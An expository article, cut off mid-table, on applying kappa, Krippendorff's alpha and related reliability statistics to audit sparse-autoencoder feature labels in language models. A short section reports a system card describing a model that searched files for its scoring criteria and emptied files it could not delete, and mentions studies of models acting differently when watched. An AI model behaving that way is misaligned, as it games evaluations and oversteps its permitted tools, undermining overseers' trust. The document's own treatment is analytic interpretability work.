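# Inter-rater reliability statistics as a check on feature labels in neural networks

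## Feature labels and what it would take to audit them

A feature label is a short description of what one part of a neural network responds to. A part that becomes active on plural nouns might get the label "plural nouns". Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, now produce these labels by the million, and language models write most of them. Inter-rater reliability statistics, which come from the social sciences, measure how closely people agree when they judge the same material separately. They could also show how much a feature label depends on which person or model wrote it.

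People need feature labels because engineers specify how a neural network learns but not what it learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. It also notes recent arguments that claims in the field should be falsifiable and reproducible. To label a unit is to make one of the smallest such claims, that the unit responds to a particular concept.

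### Neurons, features and polysemantic units

A unit is any part of a network that gets its own label. The most familiar unit is the neuron. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, a neuron is one dimension in the middle of a feed-forward layer, and it fires when its activation is above zero. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) explain in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that neurons are hard to label because a single neuron often fires on diverse and seemingly unrelated inputs. Such a unit is polysemantic, while a monosemantic unit responds to one concept. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents concepts as directions in its activation space and fits in more concepts than the space has dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions. Each neuron then helps represent many concepts.

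A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, which researchers train to undo this mixing. Its encoder turns the model's activations at one point, *x*, into a much longer list of values, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild *x* from that list:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each entry in the list is a feature. The value f_i(x) is how strongly feature *i* fires, d_i is its direction in activation space, and b is a constant. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activations and the total amount of firing, so a few features from a large pool have to account for each piece of text.

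*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. The largest SAE had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 fired on any one token (a word or piece of a word). One of these features fires on references to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images. The SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, and feature labels don't describe the rest. Some features may also be polysemantic, and a single label describes those poorly.

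### How a unit gets its label

People used to label neurons by hand, reading the texts on which a neuron fired and writing down what they had in common. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used GPT-4 to write the labels and score them. OpenAI released the results for every neuron in GPT-2 and called the explanations "imperfect". Feldhus and Kopf report that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

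The procedure has kept the same outline since then. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) illustrate it with a real SAE feature in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They first ran the model over a sample of 10 million tokens, mostly web text, and recorded where each feature fired. This one fired on fragments such as "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". Next, an explainer, the language model Llama 3.1 70B, read a selection of activating examples and described what they shared. In the full pipeline it gets 40 examples, each 32 tokens long, with the firing tokens marked and their strengths listed. For this feature it wrote "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change, often indicating a return", and also mentioned reversals and shifts of position, state or context. Finally, a scorer, also a language model, received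 the label with a different set of snippets and predicted which ones would make the feature fire. In the illustration, it picked three of the five snippets.

Explaining a million features this way costs about $200, far less than paying people to read the examples, but it means nobody looks at most of the labels.

Scorers commonly apply one of three tests. In simulation, the scorer uses the label to predict how strongly the unit fires at each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. In detection, the scorer says whether a whole text activates the unit. In fuzzing, the scorer sees texts with certain tokens marked and says whether those tokens are the ones that activate the unit. A label that names the right words but omits the context they need can do well at fuzzing and worse at detection. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate, on a four-point scale,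 how well 81 labels fitted about 700 snippets. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, so the automatic scores follow human judgement only loosely.

The choice of examples also affects the wording. When the explainer was given only the strongest activating examples, it tended to write concise, specific labels that missed the weaker firings. Some labels were too broad to be much use when the examples came from the whole range. One setting in the pipeline can therefore give the same unit two rather different labels, and a reader cannot tell this from the published label alone.

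### Content analysis

Social scientists faced a similar problem much earlier when they studied newspapers and broadcasts. In content analysis, researchers systematically sort texts, images or recordings into categories so that they can count and compare them. They write a codebook that defines the categories and gives rules for doubtful cases. Two or more coders then apply it independently to the same material, and a reliability coefficient summarises how well their codes match.

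Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, describe an example in which five observers rated 40 newspaper articles about a political race, drawn at random from one week's coverage. After training, each observer independently judged whether an article made the challenger look like a sure loser (0), somewhat competitive (1), competitive (2) or a likely winner (3). Coders who guess will sometimes agree by luck, so the usual reliability coefficients, including Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, correct for chance. Alpha for these ratings was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 means the ratings have no statistical relation to the articles. Hayes and Krippendorff call this modest reliability.

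They also set conditions on how the data are produced. All observers must follow the same instructions and work separately. The items should be a random, or nearly random, sample of the material in question. The observers should be common enough that similar people can be found elsewhere. If only the inventor of a codebook can apply it, a high coefficient doesn't show how a stranger would use it.

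Feature labelling fits these terms fairly well. The items are units, each represented by its activating examples, the coders are people or language models, and the code is a label or a rating of a label. Templeton and colleagues came close to this format when they wrote a rubric, in effect a small codebook, for rating how well a feature's description fits the text that activates it, from 0 (completely irrelevant) to 3 (cleanly identifies the text). But they had only one model, Claude 3 Opus, apply it, and we can't tell from one coder's ratings what a second coder would have chosen.

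### Reliability, validity and the missing answer key

*Reliability vs. Validity* (2025), a teaching handout from Cleveland State University, defines reliability as the extent to which a procedure gives the same results on repeated trials. For coded material, this means agreement between coders. Validity is the extent to which a procedure measures the intended concept and only that. If the five newspaper observers had been told to judge the challenger's prospects by the length of the article, they would have agreed almost perfectly, but their ratings would have been a poor measure of tone.

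Coders can also agree on a wrong label for a feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a model to write better labels, describes a feature previously labeled "third-person singular verbs". Texts written to fit that label failed to activate the feature. It actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Since "hates" is a third-person singular verb, several coders looking at the same few titles could easily have agreed on the wrong label.

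The conventional view in content analysis is that agreement between coders is necessary for validity but does not establish it. *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement* disputes that agreement is necessary, arguing that some texts are ambiguous and that disagreement over them can reflect a true property of the text instead of a coder's error. One could raise the same objection about polysemantic units, since two coders who label a unit differently may each have described part of what it does.

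Content analysts measure accuracy by comparing codes with a trusted standard. *Reliability and Validity*, a textbook chapter on content analysis, ranks accuracy as the strongest form of reliability but adds that such standards are rare, so reproducibility is often the best that researchers can test. Feature labels also lack such a standard, because no engineer specified what a given feature should respond to. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a method that generates labels from a feature's direction and grades them against filtered labels from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features. The paper acknowledges that the grade measures consistency with those reference labels, not absolute correctness. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), on AI agents' use of tools, likewise treats Neuronpedia's descriptions as a cross-check rather than ground truth.

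Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, consider a label fully correct if the neuron fires on all the texts that refer to the named concept and on no others. Nobody can check every possible text, so any test relies on a sample. The larger difficulty is that a person or a scorer has to judge whether each text refers to the concept, whereas anyone with access to the network can measure whether the neuron fires. One of the snippets in Paulo and colleagues' illustration concerns the term "regression", and the label leaves open whether that counts as directional movement or return. The label's score depends on what the scorer decides. Feldhus and Kopf make a related complaint about simulation, that a high score may reflect the scorer's skill at matching patterns rather than a good description.

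### Labels as evidence in safety work

Labels matter because developers use them to decide whether a model has behaved dangerously, as well as to browse features. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card, its account of pre-release testing, for Claude Mythos Preview. The company had identified SAE features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and flagged training transcripts in which one of them fired unusually strongly. In one transcript, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" fired while the model searched the file system for the criteria for scoring its work. In another, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired when the model, which had no tool for deleting files, emptied them instead. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model represented what it was doing as morally wrong.

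That inference depends heavily on the wording of the label. If a second coder had looked at the same activating examples and written "apologies and regret", the transcript would support a weaker conclusion. To supplement the labels, Anthropic removed groups of transcripts in which a feature had fired only because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction, and people reviewed the most worrying of the rest. It also ran steering experiments, in which it added a feature's direction to the model's activations and observed the effect on the model's behaviour. Strongly amplifying a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model more likely to refuse a risky action. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature carries a negative connotation along with its subject matter, which is all the label mentions.

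Other researchers use labels at an earlier stage, when selecting features. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) examines why models behave differently when they believe they are being watched, and it uses Neuronpedia's annotations to help select features. *AuditBench* (2026) tests techniques for finding hidden behaviours in models. One tool it gives its auditing agents returns SAE features with written explanations, after another model has discarded those it classifies as low-level or syntactic. In both cases, an error in a label could change which features the investigators see.

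Anthropic's practice has changed since the spring. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, reports evidence from natural language autoencoders, which describe the activation at a single token in free text. This method provides no set of labels to check in advance, but one can still test whether a second description of the same activation would match the first.

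### What "auditable" means

A label is auditable if an outsider can redo the labelling from the records and learn how often the result would differ. The outsider can then estimate how much the published wording depends on the particular coder, prompt or selection of examples, though an auditable label may still be false.

Redoing the work requires records that identify the model, the SAE and the feature. The records must also include the texts the researchers searched, the rule for picking activating examples, the prompt or codebook, and each coder's answer before any discussion. Some of this record-keeping already exists. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a language-model agent that proposes a hypothesis about a feature, tests it against real activations and refines it. The workflow saves the explanations and their test accuracy,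 and its instructions also require a saved record of every rejection. Leaving out the failed attempts would make a list of labels look more dependable than it is.

A complete log of one labelling run documents only how that label was produced. To estimate how often another run would give a different label, someone has to relabel the same units without seeing the first labels, and relabel enough of them to make the estimate useful. They also need a rule for when two labels count as the same. "Plural nouns" and "words ending in -s" cover many of the same English words, but "children" fits only the first label and the verb "runs" fits only the second.

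## How Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are computed

The simplest labelling task to score is one that avoids comparing different wordings. Two coders see the same published label and the same activating examples, and each answers yes or no to whether the label is adequate. Suppose they do this separately for 200 features, with these results:

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
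| Coder A: yes | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Coder A: no | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The coders gave the same answer for 160 of the 200 features, so their raw agreement is 0.80. This overstates their reliability, because two people answering by coin toss would agree on about 100 of the 200.

Raw agreement also depends on how many answers the coders can choose from. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, note that coders who pick at random agree half the time with two equally likely categories and a third of the time with three. A researcher could therefore raise the figure by merging categories. Raw agreement also rises when one answer is much more common than the others. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives an example in which two observers agree on 68% of cases even though their ratings are statistically independent.

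### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to correct for chance when two coders sort items into unordered categories, and Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, review the many extensions that followed. Let p_o be the observed agreement and p_e the agreement one would expect by chance. The coders could beat chance by at most 1 − p_e, and they actually beat it by p_o − p_e. Kappa is the ratio of the two:

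$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Cohen's kappa is 1 when the coders always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often.

Cohen worked out p_e from each coder's own totals. If coder A puts a share p_Ak of the items in category k, coder B puts a share p_Bk there, and their choices are independent, then both choose k for a share p_Ak × p_Bk of the items. Adding up the categories gives

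$$p_e = \sum_k p_{Ak}\, p_{Bk}$$

In the example, each coder said yes to half the features. By chance, both would say yes to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of them and no to another 0.25, so p_e is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60, which means the coders' agreement was 60% of the way from chance to perfect.

If all 40 disagreements ran in one direction, with coder A saying yes and coder B saying no, coder A would have approved 120 labels and coder B only 80. Raw agreement would still be 0.80, but p_e would fall to 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. Kappa would therefore rise to 0.62, even though coder A would now be consistently more lenient than coder B.

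Hayes and Krippendorff object to kappa for this reason, since a systematic difference between coders is evidence of unreliability. Artstein and Poesio think the paradox is smaller than it looks, because kappa measures chance agreement between the two particular coders who produced the data. Testing whether other coders could reproduce the labels requires the chance agreement between arbitrary coders, which is calculated from everyone's pooled answers. An audit of feature labels usually needs this pooled calculation, because the outsider who repeats the work will not be one of the original coders.

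### Krippendorff's alpha

Alpha uses pooled answers, and it measures disagreement instead of agreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement one would expect if the codes had no connection with the items.

The calculation starts from a coincidence table, which counts pairs of codes for the same item without recording who gave which code. Each feature enters the table twice, once with A's code first and once with B's code first. A feature with one yes and one no therefore adds 1 to the yes–no cell and 1 to the no–yes cell, while a feature with two yeses adds 2 to the yes–yes cell. The 200 features produce 400 entries, one for each code:

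| | yes | no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| no | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 400 |

The mismatched cells hold 80 of the 400 entries, so D_o is 0.20. To find D_e, imagine writing the 400 codes on slips of paper, mixing them up and drawing two. The first slip is a yes with probability 200/400. The second is then a no with probability 200/399, because one slip has already gone. The same two answers can also come out in the opposite order, so

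$$D_e = 2 \times \frac{200}{400} \times \frac{200}{399} \approx 0.501$$

and alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.501, or about 0.60. To three decimals it is 0.601, slightly above kappa because of the missing slip. This correction matters more in small samples. With 20 features in the same proportions, alpha would be 0.61.

If the same rater had said yes in all 40 disagreements, the coincidence table and alpha would not change. The pooled codes would still contain 200 yeses and 200 noes.

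The general formulas add a distance between codes:

$$D_o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_c \sum_k o_{ck}\,\delta^2_{ck} \qquad\qquad D_e = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_c \sum_k n_c\, n_k\,\delta^2_{ck}$$

Here o_ck is the entry in row c and column k of the coincidence table, n_c is the total of row c, and n is the total of the whole table. The term δ²_ck is the squared distance between codes c and k. For nominal data (categories with no order), it is 0 when the codes match and 1 when they differ, as in the yes-or-no example.

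### Several coders, missing codes and graded ratings

The same formulas work for any number of coders, and they still work when some codes are missing. Suppose three coders rate how well the labels of five features fit, from 0 (does not fit) through 1 (fits partly) to 2 (fits well), and coder C skips feature 4:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
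| Coder A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Coder B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Coder C | 2 | 1 | 0 | – | 1 |

A feature with *m* codes has *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of codes. Each pair adds 1/(*m* − 1) to the coincidence table, so that every code counts once. Feature 1 has six pairs, all of them 2–2, and adds 6 × ½ = 3 to that cell. Feature 2 also has six pairs, two in each of the 2–2, 2–1 and 1–2 cells, and adds 2 × ½ = 1 to each cell. Feature 4 has only two codes, so it has two pairs, and each adds 1 to the 1–1 cell. If only one person had coded a feature, it would have no pairs and would drop out of the calculation.

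| | 0 | 1 | 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |

With the nominal distance, the mismatched cells sum to 4 out of 14, so the observed disagreement D_o is 0.286. The expected disagreement is 2 × (5×4 + 5×5 + 4×5)/(14 × 13) = 0.714, so alpha is 0.60.

That figure ignores the order of the ratings, so a 0 against a 2 counts the same as a 1 against a 2. For interval data, where the steps on the scale are equal, the squared distance is (c − k)². Both disagreements in the table are one step apart, so D_o stays at 0.286. But D_e rises to 1.538, because two codes drawn at random would often be a 0 and a 2, which counts four times as much as a one-step difference. Alpha becomes 0.81.

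If coder C had given feature 5 a 2 instead of a 1, nominal alpha would drop only from 0.60 to 0.59, while interval alpha would drop from 0.81 to 0.58.

Ordinal data have an order but no fixed spacing. For these, Krippendorff measures the distance between two ranks by how many codes lie between them:

$$\delta^2_{ck} = \left(\sum_{g=c}^{k} n_g - \frac{n_c + n_k}{2}\right)^2$$

In the small table, the distance from 0 to 1 is 5 + 4 − 4.5 = 4.5, and the distance from 0 to 2 is 14 − 5 = 9. The second distance is twice the first, as on an interval scale, so ordinal alpha is also 0.81. Ordinal and interval alpha usually differ a little when some ratings are more common than others.

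The choice of distance function can change alpha substantially. Hayes and Krippendorff reported an ordinal alpha of 0.76 for their newspaper ratings. Treating the four ratings as unordered categories gives 0.48, because most of the disagreements were only one rank apart. An alpha for a graded rubric, such as the 0-to-3 scale that Templeton and colleagues used for feature descriptions, is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers state which distance function they chose.

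Researchers can also write their own distance functions. Artstein and Poesio note that alpha works with any distance that is zero for identical codes. They add that different defensible distances can give different alphas for the same data, a problem that also arises when coders give a unit more than one label.

### Scott's pi, Fleiss' kappa and weighted kappa

Scott's pi is older than kappa, dating from 1955. It has the same form, (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), but it takes chance agreement from the pooled shares. If p_k is the share of all codes, from both coders, that fall in category k, then

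$$p_e = \sum_k p_k^2$$

In the 200-feature example, pi is 0.60 whether the disagreements are balanced or all in one direction. Nominal alpha for two coders is pi plus the small-sample correction. Pi is never higher than kappa on the same data, and the two are equal when both coders use the categories in the same proportions.

In 1971 Joseph Fleiss extended this to more coders. With three or more, an item can be partly agreed on, so Fleiss took the share of pairs of coders who match. If *m* coders judge item *i*, and n_ik of them choose category k, the agreement on that item is

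$$P_i = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_k n_{ik}(n_{ik}-1)$$

If two coders say yes and one says no, one of the three pairs of coders agrees, so P_i is 1/3. Observed agreement is the average of P_i over all items, and chance agreement again comes from the pooled shares. Fleiss called the result kappa, but Artstein and Poesio point out that it generalises Scott's pi and that the name has caused confusion. A paper that reports "kappa" for five coders has probably used Fleiss' version.

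Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of codes for every item, so one would have to leave out feature 4 in the three-coder table. Fleiss' kappa for the remaining four features is 0.47. Nominal alpha for all five was 0.60, partly because it includes the agreement between coders A and B on feature 4. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* recommends alpha when codes are missing or the categories have an order.

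Cohen published weighted kappa in 1968. It keeps the two coders and their separate category shares, but lets some disagreements count more than others:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, p_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, p_{Ai}\, p_{Bj}}$$

Here p_ij is the share of items that coder A put in category i and coder B put in category j, and w_ij is the weight of that disagreement. A common choice is the quadratic weight. For K ordered categories,

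$$w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(K-1)^2}$$

On a scale from 0 to 2, quadratic weighted kappa gives a one-step disagreement a weight of 0.25 and a two-step disagreement a weight of 1. With only two categories, it equals ordinary kappa. Quadratic weighted kappa is closely related to interval alpha, and both are related to the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variance in scores that comes from stable differences between the things scored.

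| Coefficient | Coders | Source of chance agreement | Degrees of disagreement | Missing codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott's pi | two | pooled codes | no | no |
| Cohen's kappa | two | each coder's own codes | no | no |
| Weighted kappa | two | each coder's own codes | yes | no |
| Fleiss' kappa | two or more | pooled codes | no | no |
| Krippendorff's alpha | two or more | pooled codes, drawn without replacement | yes | yes |

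The choice between pooled and separate shares often makes little difference in practice. Artstein and Poesio ran an annotation study with 18 coders and compared alpha with a variant that used each coder's own shares. The two never differed beyond the third decimal place. The difference can be larger with only two coders.

### Confidence intervals

A coefficient from 200 features is an estimate of how coders would do on all the features that nobody coded twice. Another random sample of 200 would give a somewhat different value. For kappa, Cohen provided an approximate standard error for large samples of N items:

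$$SE \approx \sqrt{\frac{p_o(1-p_o)}{N(1-p_e)^2}}$$

For the worked example this is 0.057. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.60 gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.71.

No comparably simple formula gives a confidence interval for every version of alpha, so researchers usually bootstrap it, which means drawing many artificial samples from the data they already have. *krippendorffsalpha* (Hughes, 2021) describes the steps for a software package. The package starts with a table of codes that has one row per item. It draws rows at random, returning each one before the next draw, until the new table has as many rows as the old, so some items will appear several times and others not at all. It then calculates D_o for the new table, keeps D_e from the original data, and computes alpha. After a thousand or so repetitions, the middle 95% of these alphas form the confidence interval.

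In the 200-feature example, about 95% of the artificial samples would contain between 29 and 51 disagreements. The corresponding alphas are 0.71 and 0.49, so the interval is practically the same as kappa's. To halve its width, the researchers would need about four times as many features.

Small samples give very wide intervals for alpha. Hughes reanalysed an example of Krippendorff's in which four coders sorted 12 items into five categories, with 7 of the 48 codes missing. Nominal alpha was 0.74, with an interval from 0.46 to 1.00. The four coders had given four different codes to one item, and removing that item raised alpha to 0.86. A single confusing feature could change alpha just as much in a small check on feature labels.

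The width of the interval also depends on what is resampled. Krippendorff (2006), in *Bootstrapping Distributions for Krippendorff's Alpha for coding predefined units*, draws pairs of codes instead of whole items. Hughes found in simulations that this method generally gives intervals that are far too narrow. In one case, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 74% of the time. This is probably because pairs from the same difficult item tend to disagree together, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated pairs would. Hayes and Krippendorff also resampled pairs for the newspaper ratings, so their interval of 0.71 to 0.81 may also be too narrow.

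Neither kind of bootstrap gives a useful interval when the coders agree on everything. Every artificial sample then has an alpha of 1, so the interval is a single point even if the coders saw only ten features. Krippendorff's instructions exclude this case.

Researchers sometimes test whether a coefficient is significantly above zero, but Artstein and Poesio quote Cohen's remark that "to know merely that κ is beyond chance is trivial". It is more useful to estimate how likely the true value is to fall below an acceptable minimum. For the newspaper ratings, Hayes and Krippendorff put that probability at 0.95 for a minimum of 0.80 and 0.01 for a minimum of 0.70. Whether the ratings count as reliable therefore depends almost entirely on the minimum chosen.

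### The customary cut-offs

Content analysts commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.800. They draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.800, and discard data with an alpha below 0.667. By this standard, the judgements on the 200 features are unusable.

These thresholds come from a textbook that Krippendorff published in 1980. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the upper one, 0.8, to a practical observation in content analysis that correlations between two hand-coded variables "tend to be insignificant" when reliability is lower than that. Carletta brought the rule into computational linguistics in 1996 and applied it to coefficients like kappa, and many researchers in that field came to treat 0.8 as a guarantee of quality. Krippendorff had proposed the lower threshold very cautiously, and in 2004 he called even 0.800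 "a pretty low standard".

Medical researchers more often use the bands for kappa from Landis and Koch's *The measurement of observer agreement for categorical data* (1977), which used clinical diagnosis as its example. Agreement is poor when kappa is negative, slight from 0 to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that.

Landis and Koch gave no evidence for putting the boundaries where they did. Fleiss later proposed different boundaries, rating kappa values above 0.75 as excellent and those below 0.40 as poor.

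On the Landis and Koch scale, the kappa of 0.60 for the 200 features is "moderate". If all the disagreements ran in one direction, kappa would be 0.62, which is "substantial", even though the coders would still agree on 160 features. The confidence interval, from 0.49 to 0.71, covers parts of both bands.

The accuracy needed to meet a fixed cut-off also depends on the number of categories in the codebook. If two coders each choose the correct category 85% of the time and spread their mistakes evenly over the others, their kappa is 0.49 with two equally common categories, 0.66 with five, and 0.69 with ten. Kappa rises because more categories reduce the agreement expected by chance, even though the coders also make the same mistake less often.

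Reidsma and Carletta mainly object that one number cannot show what kind of mistakes the coders made. They simulated 3,000 items with known correct labels, then corrupted the labels to imitate human coding. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted items and tested it on the other 1,000, once against the corrupted labels and once against the correct ones. When the errors were random, the network did better against the correct labels, so the usual test against human coding understated its accuracy.

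When the simulated coder overused one label, however, the network learned to overuse it too, and at lower values of kappa the usual test overstated the network's accuracy. When the inputs were only weakly related to the correct labels, this could happen even with kappa above 0.8. Reidsma and Carletta conclude that no single threshold is right for all uses of coded data.

The simulation concerned training data, but the same distinction applies to feature labels. If coders make scattered mistakes about which features concern deception, a search for such features will miss some and return some irrelevant ones. If they all write "deception" for any feature that fires on fiction, the search will return a whole group of wrong features, and their agreement on those features will raise the coefficient. Publishing the individual codes alongside alpha would at least let an outsider check which categories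 the coders confuse and whether one coder uses a label more than the others.

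## What the coefficients assume

Anyone can compute kappa or alpha from a table of codes, but the result measures reliability only if the coding met certain conditions. *Assessing interrater agreement* (2018) loosely defines agreement as the propensity of raters "to independently classify a given subject" into the same predefined category. The items and categories must therefore exist before coding begins, and the coders must work independently. Chance correction adds two more assumptions, about whom the coders represent and what they would do if they paid no attention. *Assumptions behind intercoder reliability indices* discusses 24 assumptions.

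### Fixed and separate items

Alpha applies to what Krippendorff calls "predefined units of analysis", so every coder must get the same list of items. Training fixes an SAE's features and each has its own number, but coders judge a feature by reading examples that activate it, so two coders who read different examples haven't really coded the same item. Researchers should give every coder the same examples if they want to test the coders, but draw new examples for each coder if they want to test the whole labelling procedure, in which case the disagreement will include the effect of sampling.

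Ordinary alpha doesn't fit tasks in which coders themselves choose the items, for instance by marking the stretch of text they think made a feature fire. Two coders may mark overlapping stretches of different lengths. Krippendorff proposed a separate coefficient for such data in 1995, noting that the earliest measure compared only how many stretches each coder had marked.

Hayes and Krippendorff also require the items to be independent. A large SAE may contain several features that fire on nearly the same texts, and a coder who misreads one will probably misread the rest. This makes the confidence interval too narrow. If the 200 features in the earlier example came in groups of four near-duplicates that always received identical codes, they would carry only as much information as 50 separate features, and the interval around the kappa of 0.60 would widen from 0.49–0.71 to 0.38–0.82. A random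 sample from millions of features should contain few close duplicates, but a search for every feature related to deception could return many.

### Exclusive and exhaustive categories

In the standard set-up that Artstein and Poesio describe, each coder gives each item exactly one category, so the categories can't overlap and must cover every case. The question "Is this label adequate?" meets both requirements if the codebook tells coders what to do when they can't decide. *AStockArena* (2026), which evaluates the decisions of AI financial agents, counted "unable to determine" as a gap on most of its questions. On one question, combining that answer with confirmed errors removed two disagreements, because a coder who was unsure and a coder who had found an error then counted as agreeing.

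Free-text labels have no fixed categories. In *TeXFix-Bench* (2026), two annotators described 168 faults in document source files in their own words, without a shared codebook. One used 22 different descriptions and the other used 120. The researchers then used synonym rules to sort these into 18 categories. The annotators agreed on 41% of the faults, and kappa was 0.34. The paper attributes the disagreement mainly to the difference in detail, which merging the descriptions could not repair. The same problem would arise if one person labelled a feature "animals" and another labelled it "small dogs in children's stories". Any kappa for free-text labels depends on the merging rules as well as the annotators.

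When several categories can apply to one item, researchers can ask a separate yes-or-no question about each. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) used this approach for ten overlapping codes on 1,482 social media posts. It could also work for units with several meanings, but most answers to each question would probably be no, which can make kappa and alpha low even when coders usually agree. The two coders in that study agreed 94.9% of the time on average, yet kappa and alpha were both around 0.51.

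### Independent and interchangeable coders

Researchers can stop coders from conferring more easily than they can ensure that the coders' mistakes are unrelated. Suppose half of a set of labels are adequate, and two coders each judge 80% of the labels correctly, erring equally often on adequate and inadequate labels. If their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the labels, and kappa will be 0.36. If they make exactly the same errors, kappa will be 1, although neither coder is any more accurate. Chance correction removes only the agreement that two unrelated sets of codes would produce. There is evidence that language-model coders share errors.

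Alpha suits an audit that other people should be able to repeat, because it treats the coders as interchangeable, however much their label totals differ. Kappa takes each coder's own labeling habits into account, which can also be useful. Artstein and Poesio give the example of an optimistic and a pessimistic stock analyst. They will agree less often than two like-minded analysts, so their advice is less reproducible, but when they do agree on a stock, an investor has better reason to trust them.

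Kappa would similarly suit a team that always uses the same lenient model and the same strict model and wants to know how far to trust the labels both accept. An audit also requires similar coders to remain available, which is doubtful for language models because their developers may withdraw them.

### What careless coders would do

Correcting for chance requires an assumption about how coders would answer if they ignored the items, and the main coefficients differ in that assumption. In the table, *p* is the pooled share of yes codes, and p_A and p_B are the shares for coders A and B.

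| Coefficient | Behaviour of careless coders | Chance agreement with two categories |
|---|---|---|
| S | choose every category equally often | 1/2 |
| Scott's pi, alpha | choose categories in the pooled proportions | p² + (1 − p)² |
| Cohen's kappa | each keep to their own proportions | p_A p_B + (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B) |
| Gwet's AC1 | toss a coin, but only for some items | 2p(1 − p) |

Alpha also corrects for small samples. S, which dates from 1954, is the simplest of these coefficients, but Hayes and Krippendorff object that unused categories inflate it. If the codebook for the 200 features had offered a third answer that nobody chose, S would have risen from 0.60 to 0.70.

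All of these coefficients are about 0.60 in the original example, where half the answers were yes. Now suppose that most of the labels are good, and the coders give these answers:

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 155 | 20 | 175 |
| Coder A: no | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Total | 175 | 25 | 200 |

The coders still agree on 160 features, so raw agreement is still 0.80. But each now says yes 87.5% of the time, and by chance they would agree on 0.875² + 0.125² = 0.781 of the features. Kappa is

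$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.781}{1 - 0.781} \approx 0.09$$

and alpha is also about 0.09. On the Landis and Koch scale, agreement has dropped from "moderate" to "slight".

An identity from Artstein and Poesio helps explain the drop. When two coders have the same totals, kappa equals the share of coder A's rejected labels that coder B also rejected, minus the share of coder A's accepted labels that coder B rejected. Here coder B rejected 5 of the 25 labels that coder A rejected (20%) and 20 of the 175 that coder A accepted (11%), so kappa is 0.09. Coder A's rejection is now a very weak guide to coder B's answer, but it was a good one in the original example, where the rates were 80% and 20%.

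### Prevalence and rare features

Prevalence, the share of items that fall in a category, is a serious problem for feature labels because most features fire rarely. Based on Templeton and colleagues' figures for their largest SAE, the average feature fired on fewer than one token in 110,000. If coders judged whether random 32-token snippets matched a feature's label, a sample of 200 snippets would usually contain no activating examples. Researchers have to add activating examples deliberately, so they choose the prevalence themselves.

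That choice can determine the coefficient. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, derived how agreement depends on prevalence when two coders make unrelated errors. The formulas give the following results for coders who are each right 95% of the time, both on texts that match a label and on texts that don't:

| Texts that match the label | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Yes codes that are correct |
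|---|---|---|---|---|
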